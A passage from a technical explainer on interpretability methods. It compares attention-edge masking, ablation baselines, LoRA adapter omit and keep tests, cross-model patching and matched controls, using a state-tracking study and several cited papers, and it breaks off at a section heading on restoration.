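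The layer-22 edge in Q8 is evidently a whole-layer bundle too, so its effect may come from one head or many. To find out, one would have to mask the edge one head at a time, or ablate each head before the layer's final matrix mixes their results.

### One position or all of them

A test can also be too coarse about position. Many automatic searches give a connection a single score for the whole prompt, usually by adding up its scores at every position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that these scores can cancel. If a connection scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, the sum is zero, and a search discards it even though it is one of the most influential connections in the model. Summing can also rank a connection with small effects at many positions above one with a large effect at a single position.

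Two rankings of the connections in GPT-2 small were compared to see how often scores cancel in practice. One used scores that could cancel across positions, and the other used absolute values, which cannot. The top 1% of the two rankings differed by 17.1%. Rankings made in the same way from different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%, so sampling noise explains little of the gap.

Keeping positions separate is easy when every prompt has the same layout, as in Q8, where each letter of the trace has a known role. Ordinary prompts differ in length, so the fifth token of one may play a different role from the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues therefore label spans of text by role, such as "subject", and combine scores only within a role.

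They also split each connection between positions into three parts: the query at the reading position, and the key and value at the position it reads. Changing the value alters what the head copies. Changing the key alters how much attention the position gets, and therefore the weights on all the other positions. Masking an edge doesn't separate these parts. The Q8 edit is at layer 12, so by layer 22 it may have changed both the key and the value at the hidden-bit token. Masking shows that the response depends on the edge, but the value could have carried the edited bit, or the edit could have changed how strongly the readout attends to that token.

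### What to put in the gap

Ablating a component means replacing its output with another value, and the value used can affect the result more than which component is ablated. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on a randomly chosen input. Counterfactual ablation uses its output on a version of the same prompt that lacks the relevant information, for example one with different names.

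*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, by Li and Janson, distinguishes two kinds of damage that these replacements can do. Deletion is the loss of information that the component supplied about the input. Spoofing is harm from the replacement itself, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put later layers into states that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the model needed the component's information.

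To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that does the least harm. Let L(a) be the average loss when the component always outputs a. If a method picks its replacement independently of the input, its loss is either L(a) or an average of L(a) over the values it picks. Neither can be lower than the minimum of L(a), so no such method can have a lower loss than the best constant. Any loss above that minimum must be due to spoofing, because the best constant carries no information about the input either.

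Li and Janson measured this gap in GPT-2 small, on prompts where the model has to work out which of two people received something. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. So about nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value.

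Optimal ablation also has drawbacks. The best constant has to be found by gradient descent for each task, and the method can't detect a component that contributes the same thing on every input. If the model needs that fixed contribution, the best constant will reproduce it and the component will appear to do nothing, whereas zero ablation would expose the dependence. Ignoring fixed contributions makes sense for a researcher who wants to know what information a component supplies, but not for one who wants to know whether the model can run without the component.

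An attention mask fits none of these categories exactly. As the worked example showed, it replaces the blocked value with an average of the other values that the head is reading. These are real values from the same run, so the result should have a plausible size. But they depend on the input, and some may carry part of the information that the researcher meant to remove. The extra weight on them can also change the behaviour by itself. Khan and colleagues trained two versions of Laya to ignore misleading names, and these followed the name on only 11.2% and 15.9% of items. When the team blocked the markers from reading the descriptions, the rates rose to between 56% and 58%. They conclude that these versions still read the name but that the description normally outweighs it. Part of the rise could also come from renormalisation, since blocking the description increases the weight on everything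 else the marker reads, including the name.

Masks can also cause spoofing, and one result for π0.5 looks like an example. Shi and colleagues blocked attention between the image and the instruction while the model was encoding them, and success fell from 93.5% to 0%. When they also stopped the movement tokens from reading the instruction, success rose to 71.5%. The natural explanation is that the first cut left the instruction tokens with misleading vectors, and the model did better once the movement tokens could no longer read them. The recovery appeared in only one of the four sets of tasks, but in that set the drop to 0% plainly overstated how much the model needed the blocked connection.

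### Masking compared with swapping

The main alternative to masking is to keep the edge but change what it carries. In the edited run, the researcher gives the readout the key and value that the hidden-bit token had in the unedited run, and keeps everything else from the edited run. This is path patching applied to an attention edge. The tokens in the two runs must line up, which is easy with a counterfactual edit because both runs use the same text.

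The two interventions remove different amounts. Take the earlier example as the edited run, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and values of 1, 0 and −1, and suppose that the first value was 0.5 before the edit. For simplicity, assume that the edit left the weights alone:

| | First value | Result | Change from the edited run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited run | 1 | 0.5 | – |
| Unedited value swapped in | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
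| Edge masked | – | −0.25 | −0.75 |

The edit raised the result from 0.2 to 0.5, and the swap takes away that 0.3 increase. The mask takes away 0.75 because it also removes the 0.5 that was there before the edit and redistributes the attention weight.

In Pearl's terms, let x₁ be the edited state, x₀ the original state and M the content of the edge. The swap compares Y(x₁, M(x₁)) with Y(x₁, M(x₀)), and the difference is the total effect minus the direct effect. The reverse swap puts the edge's edited content into an otherwise unedited run. This gives Pearl's indirect effect, which is also how Haklay and colleagues define the indirect effect of an edge. The two swaps can give different results when effects interact, but both isolate the difference the edit made. A mask gives the edge content it had in neither run, so the change it causes is not an indirect effect of the edit.

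For Q8, masking the layer-22 edge and swapping in its unedited content should give different scores. Masking left CUS near 0, as expected if the readout then receives no hidden bit. If the edge is the only carrier of that bit, swapping should give the readout the original bit. The model should then follow the original state again, and CUS should fall to about −0.96, its value when the team patched random directions. If CUS stayed well above that level after the swap, some of the edited value would be reaching the readout by another path.

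The percentages in the decision rule would need adjusting for such a test. A fall in CUS from 0.595 to −0.96 is a relative reduction of 261%. A swap that lowered CUS only to 0.119 would meet the 80% threshold, but the model would still be more likely to follow the edited state than the original one.

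## How are adapter components removed, and what have such tests found?

Removing part of an adapter takes away only what fine-tuning added there, so it can show which of the trained changes a new behaviour depends on. Masking an attention edge blocks everything the edge carries, including what the model learned to send in pretraining.

### Going back to the pretrained weights

A matrix with an adapter turns its input x into

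Wx + (α/r)B(Ax)

A researcher removes the adapter by setting the second term to zero, which leaves the pretrained matrix W. The adapter that Shih and colleagues trained has 196 separate updates, because it covers seven matrices in each of 28 layers (the query, key, value and output matrices in attention, and three in the MLP). A researcher can remove one update, all seven in a layer, all those of one type (such as the value updates), or a group of neighbouring components.

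Researchers can also remove smaller parts of an adapter. Each head has its own rows in the query matrix, so resetting only those rows to their pretrained values removes part of the adapter from a single head. The model adds the adapter term separately at each token position, so a researcher could switch it off at one position and leave it on elsewhere. Researchers usually switch it off at every position.

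Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, explain why the pretrained weights W are a better replacement than zero. Zeroing a head also removes whatever it did before fine-tuning, so the result mixes what fine-tuning contributed with the damage from losing the head. Restoring W measures only what fine-tuning contributed. W is also a more natural reference because the pretrained model worked with it.

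However, the mixed model has pretrained weights in layer 14 and adapted weights everywhere else, a combination that was never trained. The adapters in later layers were trained to work with the adapted layer 14, so some of the damage can come from the mismatch.

### Why rank-one components are not unique

An adapter of rank r looks as if it has even smaller natural units. If b₁ to bᵣ are the columns of B and a₁ to aᵣ are the rows of A, then

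BA = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + bᵣaᵣ

Each term is a rank-one component that measures how far the input points along aₖ and adds that amount of bₖ to the output. The adapter in the state-tracking study has 16 of these per matrix, or 3,136 in all. Removing them one at a time seems like an obvious way to find the one that matters.

The trouble is that this split is arbitrary when r is greater than 1. For any invertible r × r matrix M,

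BA = (BM)(M⁻¹A)

The right-hand side has different columns and rows but the same product, so the model behaves identically. Suppose r = 2 and B and A are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so the update maps the input (3, 5) to itself. Removing the first component leaves (0, 5). Now let M have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The columns of BM are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the rows of M⁻¹A are (1, −1) and (0, 1). The full update still gives (3, 5), but removing its first component leaves (5, 5).

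The model's predictions depend only on the product of B and A, so fitting those predictions doesn't favour one split of the product over another. Penalising large entries in B and A wouldn't determine the split either, because a rotation M leaves the overall size of both matrices unchanged. A claim that "component 7 carries the effect" therefore depends partly on where the optimiser happened to stop. Removing a whole matrix, layer or band avoids the problem because it deletes the entire product.

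One remedy is the singular value decomposition, which splits BA into perpendicular components ordered by size. The decomposition is normally unique, but the largest components are not necessarily the most causally important. Shih and colleagues had a similar problem when they built the edit for D8, the companion task. The direction along which the activations varied most did not work as an edit by itself, so they had to add a second direction.

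The other remedy is to train with r = 1, so that M is a single number and each matrix has exactly one component. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, did this with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a 64-layer model. They trained the adapter on 1,000 worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Its 448 components recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement that full fine-tuning gave on three benchmarks. The adapter's trainable parameters numbered less than 0.03% of the model's parameter count. When they zeroed the adapter one layer at a time, the model's output probabilities shifted most for layers 44, 45, 46 and 62.

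### Omit tests and keep tests

A part of an adapter can be tested in two ways. An omit test removes that part and keeps the rest, while a keep test removes everything except that part. Perlman and colleagues describe the first as a test of whether the part is necessary and the second as a test of whether it is sufficient. Write F(S) for the model's score when only the adapters in the set S are active, and N for the set of all adapters. For a part c,

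omit effect = F(N) − F(N without c)

keep effect = F(c alone) − F(no adapters)

The keep effect and the omit effect are equal if every part contributes independently. If either of two parts can supply the whole improvement, each has a full keep effect and an omit effect of zero. If the improvement needs both, each has a keep effect of zero and a full omit effect. So a part with only a keep effect is probably redundant, and a part with only an omit effect probably works together with others. The omit effect can also be small because the score is close to its maximum, even if the parts do quite different things.

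Perlman and colleagues ran both tests on RankLLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model that scores how relevant a passage is to a search query. They used 50 queries, each with one relevant passage among 100. Their main measure was NDCG, which is 1 when the relevant passage always ranks first and falls as that passage moves down the list. The pretrained model scored 0.199 and the fully adapted one 0.911. The team removed only attention adapters, from single heads, single layers and windows of six layers.

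In both tests, the middle layers mattered most. Omitting the window of layers 13 to 18 reduced performance the most, and keeping windows within layers 10 to 18 raised NDCG by more than 0.4, over half of the total gain of 0.712. A second version of the model, trained on whole documents, showed the same pattern in layers 7 to 16.

The tests agreed less in the later layers. Many heads from layer 25 onwards helped when the team kept only their adapted weights, but performance was slightly better when several heads between layers 19 and 32 had their pretrained weights and everything else was adapted. Perlman and colleagues interpret a region that is sufficient but not necessary as a sign of redundancy.

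The "over half" figure needs a caveat, because the team left the MLP adapters on in every condition but measured the keep effect against a model with no adapters. The gain of 0.4 therefore includes whatever the MLP adapters achieve on their own. That may be a lot, because keeping almost any single attention layer gave roughly the same gain, as one would expect if most of it came from the shared MLP adapters. This doesn't affect the ranking of the windows, since the MLP adapters were the same for each, or the omit results, which compare each model with the fully adapted one.

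### Attention adapters and MLP adapters

When there are only two groups, omitting one is the same as keeping the other. Ward and colleagues removed all the attention adapters from their reasoning model, then separately all the MLP adapters, and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond):

| | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
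|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 23.3% | 83.4% | 49.0% |
| Full adapter | 50.0% | 91.0% | 58.1% |
| Attention adapters removed | 36.7% | 90.0% | 51.5% |
| MLP adapters removed | 13.3% | 84.4% | 50.5% |

Removing the MLP adapters lowered scores more than removing the attention adapters on all three benchmarks, and Ward and colleagues conclude that the MLP adapters contribute more. The evidence comes mostly from MATH500, where the gap between the last two rows is 28 questions out of 500. The gap is 7 out of 30 on AIME and 2 out of 198 on GPQA Diamond. The MLP matrices are wider, so their adapters have about three times as many trainable parameters, and the comparison doesn't show that an MLP adapter would do more than an attention adapter of the same size.

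The table also shows how much the two groups interact. On MATH500, the MLP adapters alone recover 87% of the gain and the attention adapters alone recover 13%, which together account for all of it. On GPQA Diamond, the shares are 28% and 17%, so more than half of the gain appears only when both groups are present. On AIME, the model scored three questions lower with only the attention adapters than with no adapter. That difference could be chance, but a mismatch between adapted and unadapted parts would also produce it.

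In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on four sets of instructions, with adapters only on the query, key and value matrices. They intervened on the output of each attention block and each MLP, and measured the change in the probability of the adapted model's top prediction. MLPs accounted for 58.4% of the total effect and attention for 41.6%. Because the MLPs had no adapters, their share does not measure the effect of MLP adapters.

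The MLPs in this model have no adapters, so the 58.4% cannot be the share of learning that happened in them. An MLP can matter because it processes the output of the adapted attention blocks, or because the model depends on it with or without adapters. To separate these explanations, Zuo and colleagues recorded each block's output with the adapters switched off and inserted it into the adapted run. The MLP share was 62% to 64%, compared with 56% to 60% in a reference measurement with no LoRA. Fine-tuning therefore seems to add only about four to six percentage points to an MLP share that was already a majority.

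Their comparison of the three attention matrices does remove adapters. The value adapters accounted for about 46% of the effect, and the query and key adapters for about 27% each. These proportions hardly varied between datasets. In this model, fine-tuning therefore changed what attention copies more than it changed either the queries or the keys, which together determine the tokens it copies from. The query and key adapters combined still accounted for more of the effect than the value adapters, at about 54%.

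The important layers varied much more between datasets. Zuo and colleagues picked the top 7 of 24 layers for each dataset and compared the lists in pairs. On average, the layers on both lists made up 39.5% of those on at least one. The Chinese and English versions of one instruction set shared six of their seven layers, but three of the other five pairs shared only layers 0, 1 and 2. A layer ranking for one task is evidently a poor guide to which layers matter for another, even within the same model.

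### Patching from one model into another

An alternative to removing an adapter is to copy an activation from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained one while both process the same text. Prakash and colleagues introduced this method, called cross-model activation patching, in 2024 while studying entity tracking, in which a model has to remember facts such as which box contains which object. According to *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026), the method let them trace an improvement from fine-tuning to one step of a circuit that the pretrained model already had.

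Patching an activation from the fine-tuned model into the pretrained model resembles a keep test, but it also brings in the effects of earlier changes. Keeping the adapter in layer 20 gives the pretrained model only that layer's weight changes, while the fine-tuned model's layer 20 activation also reflects every change in the layers before it. A late component can therefore score highly even if its own weights barely changed. For the same reason, scores for single components can count the same effect twice. In Asiaee's example, a change passes from u to v to the output. Patching either u or v alone recovers the whole change, and patching both recovers no more than that.

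Asiaee applied the method to Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model, after fine-tuning all its weights separately for three tasks. Asiaee tested 384 attention heads and 24 MLPs, measuring the log-probability of the reference answer, including the marker that ends it. Asiaee then ranked the components by their individual scores and patched the top five together. These five recovered 93% of the improvement on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 103% on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, the top five recovered 34% and the top sixteen recovered 69%.

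The first two results are less impressive than they look, because the five components mostly carried the habit of giving a short answer and stopping. On MMLU, 89% of the improvement was in predicting the end marker, and the fine-tuned model answered 23.9% of questions correctly, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. On PubMedQA, about 60% of the improvement was in predicting the end marker, and the model answered "yes" to 99.7% of the questions. On GSM8K, the end marker accounted for only 6% of the improvement, which was spread over many more components.

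Of all these studies, keep and omit tests also disagree most strikingly on GSM8K. Patching all the attention heads recovered 73.5% of the improvement, and patching everything recovered 100.4%. Patching only the MLPs made the model worse than the pretrained one by 1.6 times the improvement. From this keep test alone, the MLP changes would seem harmful, but omitting them loses the last 27% of the improvement.

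### Choosing where to train

Asiaee tested whether it helps to put a small adapter on just the few components that appear to carry a skill. The test trained adapters on some of the 24 layers of Pythia-410M. One method chose the layers containing the highest-scoring heads, and another chose layers at random. All the adapters in a comparison had the same number of trainable parameters.

Choosing layers by their patching scores gave no clear advantage over choosing them at random. On GSM8K, the average error was 1.310 for layers chosen by patching, 1.278 for random layers, and 1.227 when the same number of parameters was spread over all the layers. On MMLU and PubMedQA, patching beat random choice, but by less than the variation between training runs. With only one to three layers to adapt, where the choice should matter most, random choice did slightly better, but both confidence intervals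 for the difference included zero.

Asiaee derives a bound that helps to explain this:

adapter's loss ≤ fine-tuned model's loss + L(δ + ε)

Here δ is the average distance between the outputs of the patched model and the fully fine-tuned one, ε is the distance between the outputs of the adapter and the patched model, and L limits how fast the loss can change with the outputs. Finding the right components makes δ small but does not reduce ε, because patching inserts precomputed activations, while an adapter has to produce them from its layer's input. A component can therefore transmit an effect without being a good place for an adapter to create it.

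The experiment tests the idea imperfectly because it chose layers by their attention heads, although MLPs were among the highest-scoring components, and because it adapted whole layers. Zuo and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a different method. They zeroed each block of the pretrained model before any fine-tuning, then trained adapters on the layers where this changed the predictions most. With 12 of 36 layers chosen this way, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 12.32, compared with 16.42 for random layers and 14.06 for the first 12. With 28 layers, however, choosing the first 28 gave a lower perplexity (6.55) than choosing by score (6.97). Their scores measure how much the pretrained model relies on each layer, which may well be a better guide to where to train than the location of the skill after training.

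### The six adapter bands in Q8

In the state-tracking scan, none of the six adapter bands removed nearly as much of the baseline CUS as the layer-22 edge did. The candidate with the second-largest effect removed only about 15% on the first split and 21% on the second, so no band can have removed more than that.

The adapter as a whole is necessary, although no tested band is. The model learned the whole skill through its adapter, so removing the entire adapter would leave the pretrained model, which did not follow the edited state.

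Redundancy is one possible reason. Each test removed only one band, so if several bands had learned overlapping parts of the skill, the others could make up for the loss. The adapter had ample capacity for such overlap, since it had rank 16 and only had to learn an eight-state puzzle, while Ward and colleagues got most of the benefit of full fine-tuning on mathematics from an adapter of rank 1.

The scan also covered only layers 12 to 27, leaving out the 84 of 196 updates that are in lower layers. The edit at layer 12 supplies a new hidden bit, but the model still needs the visible coordinate and the next move to work out what follows. Adapters in the lower layers may have put that information into a form the later layers could use.

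The pretrained weights may also carry much of the response. Pretrained models commonly have attention that copies information from an earlier token, so the layer-22 edge could exist in some form without its adapter. Masking the edge would then remove the connection entirely, while removing the layer-22 adapter would only weaken it. Since CUS counts only the model's top answer, the weaker connection might still be enough to leave that answer unchanged.

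The strength of the evidence from the low scores depends on how wide the bands were. The probes could read the next hidden bit only in the last few layers. If removing a band that covered all the adapters in those layers had little effect, the learning that matters would have to be mostly elsewhere, and largely pretrained late layers would finish the computation. If the bands were narrow, their low scores would be weak evidence. Removing bands in pairs, or keeping only one at a time, would help separate redundancy from the other explanations.

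A band and an edge don't belong in the same ranking. Masking an edge changes what one position reads from one other position in one layer. Removing a band changes the computation at every token position, including all the earlier moves and states, so it can do damage in many more ways, and a high score would be weaker evidence that the band carries the edited value. A low score is also weaker evidence that the band doesn't carry it, because removing a band leaves working pretrained weights in place, whereas a masked edge delivers nothing. Shih and colleagues acknowledge the problem elsewhere in the study, where they leave the bands out of a comparison with randomly chosen edges because the two are not comparable.

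A fairer comparison would remove the adapter only where the edge uses it. In layer 22, this would mean removing the query adapter at the readout and the key and value adapters at the hidden-bit token, while leaving the output matrix alone. If CUS stayed near 0.595, the pretrained weights in that layer would be enough to carry the bit, and the essential training must have happened elsewhere. If CUS fell to about zero, fine-tuning would have created the connection, or at least made it strong enough to use.

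## What does a matched control rule out?

Masking an attention edge has side effects, such as putting extra weight on the remaining tokens. In Q8, these side effects could lower CUS even if the layer-22 edge carried nothing relevant. A matched control repeats the intervention on a similar component, with similar side effects, to see whether CUS also falls.

### Masking the other half of the state

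In the trace J P M R, J is the current visible coordinate, P is the current hidden bit, and M is the readout. The main test stops M from attending to P in layer 22, and the control stops M from attending to J in the same layer. Masking P reduced CUS to about zero, while masking J made a net difference of about one answer in 400 on each split. So the drop in CUS doesn't come from cutting just any edge into the readout at that layer.

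The control result is surprising at first because the next hidden bit also depends on the visible coordinate. For each of the four moves, two visible coordinates keep the bit and two flip it. A model with access to the move and the hidden bit but not the visible coordinate would predict the next bit correctly half the time, and its CUS would be about zero. The control did not reduce CUS to that level, so the visible coordinate must reach the computation another way.

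The readout could work out the current visible coordinate from its own token, M, which is the next visible coordinate. Each move flips a known digit, so M and the move together determine the current coordinate. For example, if M is 11 and the move was Q, the current coordinate must be 01, so the readout doesn't need to read J. The readout could also have read J in a different layer, or an earlier layer could have copied J into the vector at P. If J was copied into P, the layer-22 edge from P would deliver both halves of the state.

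The readout may therefore not use the control edge, which would make masking it a weak test. The test shows that masking alone does no harm, but not that CUS would hold up if a layer-22 edge that the readout does use were masked. The layer-22 edge from the next-move token would be a better comparison, because the readout has to get the move from somewhere. The scan probably included this edge (32 edges over 16 layers is two per layer), and no candidate other than the top one removed more than 0.110 of CUS. But the move may also reach the readout in a different layer.

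Khan and colleagues blocked attention from Laya's markers to different parts of the input in layers 14 to 17. Blocking the markers from their own option's name removed most of the model's tendency to follow misplaced names. Blocking them from the question, the text or the other options had no effect. Blocking them from their own option's description made the model follow the name more often, so Laya evidently relies on the description edges too. The description control therefore rules out the explanation that cutting any edge the marker depends on weakens the tendency.

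### Changing the destination instead

In the companion task D8, Shih and colleagues removed four edges together and added a second control, which masks the edge from the same source to an off-target destination (a position other than the readout). If CUS had collapsed there too, the hidden-bit token might be one the model needs at every position, like the first token of a prompt in GPT-like models.

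It is easy to choose a control mask that can't affect the result. Attention only runs backwards, so a mask at any position after the readout can't change the prediction there, and CUS would stay exactly the same whatever the source carried. In D8, the control mask lowered average CUS over ten splits from 0.783 to 0.769, with a small drop in nine of them, so it must have acted somewhere that can influence the readout. Masking the visible-coordinate edges in D8 did not lower CUS on any of the ten splits.

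### What a control can hold fixed

Each property that a control shares with the target excludes a different explanation:

| Shared property | Explanation excluded if the effect survives the control |
|---|---|
| Layer | Any cut at this depth does the damage |
| Destination | The readout fails whenever it loses an input |
| Source token | The model fails whenever any position loses this token |
| Token type | Losing any token with this role does the damage |
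| Attention weight | The damage comes from moving a lot of attention elsewhere |
| Size of contribution | Any equally large change to the residual stream would do the same |

The visible-coordinate control matches the layer and the destination, and it roughly matches the token type because J and P are both state letters. It doesn't guarantee a match on either of the last two rows.

Those two rows are related but different. Write w for the weight on the masked edge, v for the value it carries and o for the head's result before masking. Masking then changes the result by

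o′ − o = w/(1 − w) × (o − v)

The first factor depends only on the weight. It is 1.5 for a weight of 0.6 and about 0.01 for a weight of 0.01, so masking a lightly weighted control edge barely changes the head's output. The second factor is the distance between the blocked value and the head's output. If the two are similar, masking even a heavily weighted edge can have little effect.

Control heads matched only by layer can differ greatly in attention weight from the heads they are compared with. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) studied models that see a marked point in one image and have to pick the matching point in a second. Zhang found 16 to 32 heads per model that compare the images. Random heads from the same layers sent only 32% to 47% as much attention from the second image to the first, so ablating them is a much milder intervention. Zhang therefore also built control sets that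 matched the original heads one by one in attention, but had to draw them from any layer, so these controls were no longer matched by layer.

Zhang also spread each token's attention to the first image evenly over that image, which changed where the attention went but not how much there was. This lowered accuracy by 17 to 32 percentage points on two of the three tasks. None of the interventions lowered accuracy by more than 6.8 points when applied to a control set, whether random or attention-matched.

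Keeping the amount of attention fixed mattered. When Zhang blocked the attention outright in Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy on drawn shapes fell by 17.4 points, but in 49% of cases the residual stream also had an abnormal length. In the remaining cases, accuracy fell by only 3.1 points. When Zhang spread the attention evenly instead, nearly all cases stayed in the normal range, and accuracy among them still fell by 18.0 points. The Q8 mask also blocks attention outright, so the length of its vector at the readout would be worth checking.

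However, components with the same attention weight can still contribute differently to the model's output. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, masked the image from sets of 100 attention heads in a model answering questions about photographs. Their score is the drop in the probability of the right answer when the photograph shows the object, minus the drop when the photograph is irrelevant. One set chosen for its attention to the object named in a question scored 0.126, while the 100 heads with the most attention to images in general scored −0.002. In Laya, average attention to the name predicted which layers mattered (a rank correlation of 0.73) but not which heads did (0.01).

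A single control can also be unrepresentative. In a different test, Kadir and Sonntag forced groups of heads to attend to one part of an image, and measured how much more probable the right answer became when that part showed the right answer than when it showed a wrong one. Random groups with the same number of heads in each layer scored anywhere from −0.34 to +0.84, so we can learn very little by comparing a chosen group with one random group. In the masking test, by contrast, random groups all scored close to zero. The visible-coordinate edge is a single control, so its strength as evidence depends on how much the results for other layer-22 edges would vary.

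### Two identities and one cultural item

In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) used a control closer to its target than most. They asked models questions such as who should speak about Feng Shui at a festival: (a) the Chinese person, (b) the Caucasian American, or (c) either. They call linking a cultural item to the identity associated with it "cultural binding".

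The score is S = log[P(c) / (P(a) + P(b))], which is high when the model treats both people equally. In the "match" prompt, one person has the related identity R and the other has an unrelated identity U. In the "mismatch" prompt, a second unrelated identity replaces R. Binding strength is the size of ΔS = S(match) − S(mismatch). If an intervention shifts the model toward (c) and raises S by the same amount in both prompts, ΔS doesn't change.

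Floro and Benedetto first looked for heads whose attention from the identities to the item best distinguished match prompts from mismatch prompts. They found two or three in each of four instruction-tuned models. They then masked the edge from the item to R in those heads only. The control masks the edge from the item to U, which is an off-target destination in the sense above because the source stays the same and the reader changes. But U's position is also one of the two possible answers, so this control is unlikely to be empty.

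The team built 847 pairs of prompts from 66 cultural items. Pairs about the same item are not independent, so they averaged the results for each item and ran their tests on 66 values. They also corrected for testing several models with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. It ranks m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/m, so with eight tests the smallest has to be below 0.00625 if it is the only one to pass. The table gives the change in binding strength, including for the base models, which are the same models before instruction tuning:

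| | R edge masked, instruct | U edge masked, instruct | R edge masked, base | U edge masked, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −23.5% | +5.8% | −9.0% | +6.7% (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-9B | −13.2% | +5.6% | −13.8% | +5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −16.4% | +5.9% | −14.5% | +11.8% (not significant) |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −12.3% | +5.3% | −17.4% | −0.5% (not significant) |

Masking R's edge weakened binding in all eight models. Masking U's edge slightly strengthened it in the four instruction-tuned models, so this control had an effect of its own.

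The two edges probably differ in weight. The heads were selected because their attention changes when R is present, and if they attend more from R than from U, masking R's edge disturbs the model more. That could explain a smaller reduction under the control, but not an increase. The opposite signs are therefore better evidence than a control with no effect would have been. Most of the binding is still unexplained, since at least three quarters of it remained in every model.

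In their second control, Floro and Benedetto masked R's edge in random heads instead of the selected ones. For each instruction-tuned model, they drew the same number of heads from the same layers, 100 times. The average change was between −0.2% and +0.2%, with a standard deviation of at most 1.0%, and none of the 400 draws matched the effect of the selected heads. This rules out the possibility that R's edge matters equally in every head of those layers. But as with Zhang's random heads, many of these heads may attend too little to the item for the mask to change much.

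### Controls on another task

Another kind of control applies the same intervention to a different task. If removing a component damages unrelated abilities just as badly, its effect on the task of interest is probably due to general damage.

Floro and Benedetto included neutral questions about items with no cultural association, such as cryptocurrency trading, where the benchmark's correct answer is (c). When they masked R's edge, the instruction-tuned models chose the associated identity on 2.2 to 4.5 percentage points fewer cultural questions, and accuracy on neutral questions rose by 0.1 to 1.2 points. A general shift towards answering (c) would also produce this pattern, because (c) is wrong on the cultural questions and right on the neutral ones. The models' preference between the two people, leaving out (c), is better evidence of a specific effect. In Mistral-7B, the probability of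 choosing R over U fell from 0.739 to 0.657 when they masked R's edge, and rose by 0.010 when they masked U's.

They also asked the models directly which identity goes with an item. Masking R's edge weakened this response too, by 4.8% to 31.1% in the instruction-tuned models. So in most of them, these edges seem to contribute to the association itself as well as to decisions based on it.

Performance on the comparison task has to be able to fall. Huang removed attention heads that helped GPT-2 small copy a word from earlier in the prompt, and used addition as the comparison. GPT-2 small got every sum wrong, so its accuracy could not fall, and Huang measured the log-probability of the correct answer instead. Removing five heads lowered it by an average of 0.412 on copying and about 0.273 on addition. The gap of 0.139 was not clearly larger than the gap from removing random heads (p = 0.078),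 and it shrank to 0.056 in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). A large part of the effect on copying may therefore be general disruption.

Kadir and Sonntag tested whether general damage could produce a high score on their measure. They masked whole layers and random sets of 200 or 400 heads, among other sets, and none scored above 0.025. Masking these sets from text was destructive, lowering the probability of the right answer by 0.23 to 0.78 on a question that needed no image.

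CUS has no such protection, because a model so damaged that it could only guess would have a CUS of about zero, like the model with its layer-22 edge masked. The decision rule must therefore separately check the model's behaviour without the edit.

### What to report about a control

The most useful extra numbers to report for a control edge are its attention weight and the size of the change caused by masking it. In Q8, the weights should be given for each head and the change for all 28 heads combined. The visible-coordinate control would be much stronger if J and P had similar values on both measures. If J had almost no weight, the control would show little more than that the masking code itself does no harm.

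The comparison also needs an interval for the difference between target and control. If one effect is significant and the other isn't, that doesn't establish that the two differ. Floro and Benedetto tested each mask against the unmasked model rather than against the other mask. This matters little in the instruction-tuned models, because two effects that are significant in opposite directions must also differ. In three of the base models, the control's effect was not significant, so the difference needs its own test.

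A paired interval, computed from the same items under both interventions, is usually narrower than an unpaired one because it removes the variation between items. In one of Kadir and Sonntag's steering tests, the chosen heads scored 0.139 and a random set from the same layers scored 0.102. The paired difference was 0.037, with an interval from 0.025 to 0.049. The chosen heads therefore steered better than that random set, but the random set still reached 73% of their score, which an interval for the chosen heads alone would not have shown.

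In Q8 the difference on the first split is 0.555, and even without pairing its interval is about 0.43 to 0.68. Pairing matters more for small effects like that of the off-target control in D8. On any one split, CUS has a margin of error of about 0.06, which is larger than the average drop of 0.014. Comparing the two conditions split by split gives an interval of about 0.005 to 0.023 for that drop. The control's effect is therefore probably not zero, but it still passes easily because it removed only about 2% of CUS and the rule for single edges allows 20%.

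## What does restoring the removed value prove?

The decision rule in the state-tracking study also requires restoration. After masking a route, Shih and colleagues put its contribution back and measured CUS again. It returned to its original value in both Q8 and D8. A route that carried nothing relevant could pass the same test, so this result does not strongly confirm that the route carries the edited value.

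### Three procedures called restoration

Researchers use the word for at least three procedures:

| Procedure | What the researcher puts back | Run that receives it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-run restoration | Everything the ablation removed | The edited run it came from | Full recovery only |
| Causal tracing | One activation from a clean run | A run on corrupted input | Anything from harm to full recovery |
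| Partial restoration | An ablated component's own output, at some token positions only | The ablated run on the same prompt | Anything from harm to full recovery |

Shih and colleagues write that a restoration "recovers the component's contribution from the clean edited run", meaning the run with the edit in place and nothing removed. This most naturally describes same-run restoration.

### Why same-run restoration has to succeed

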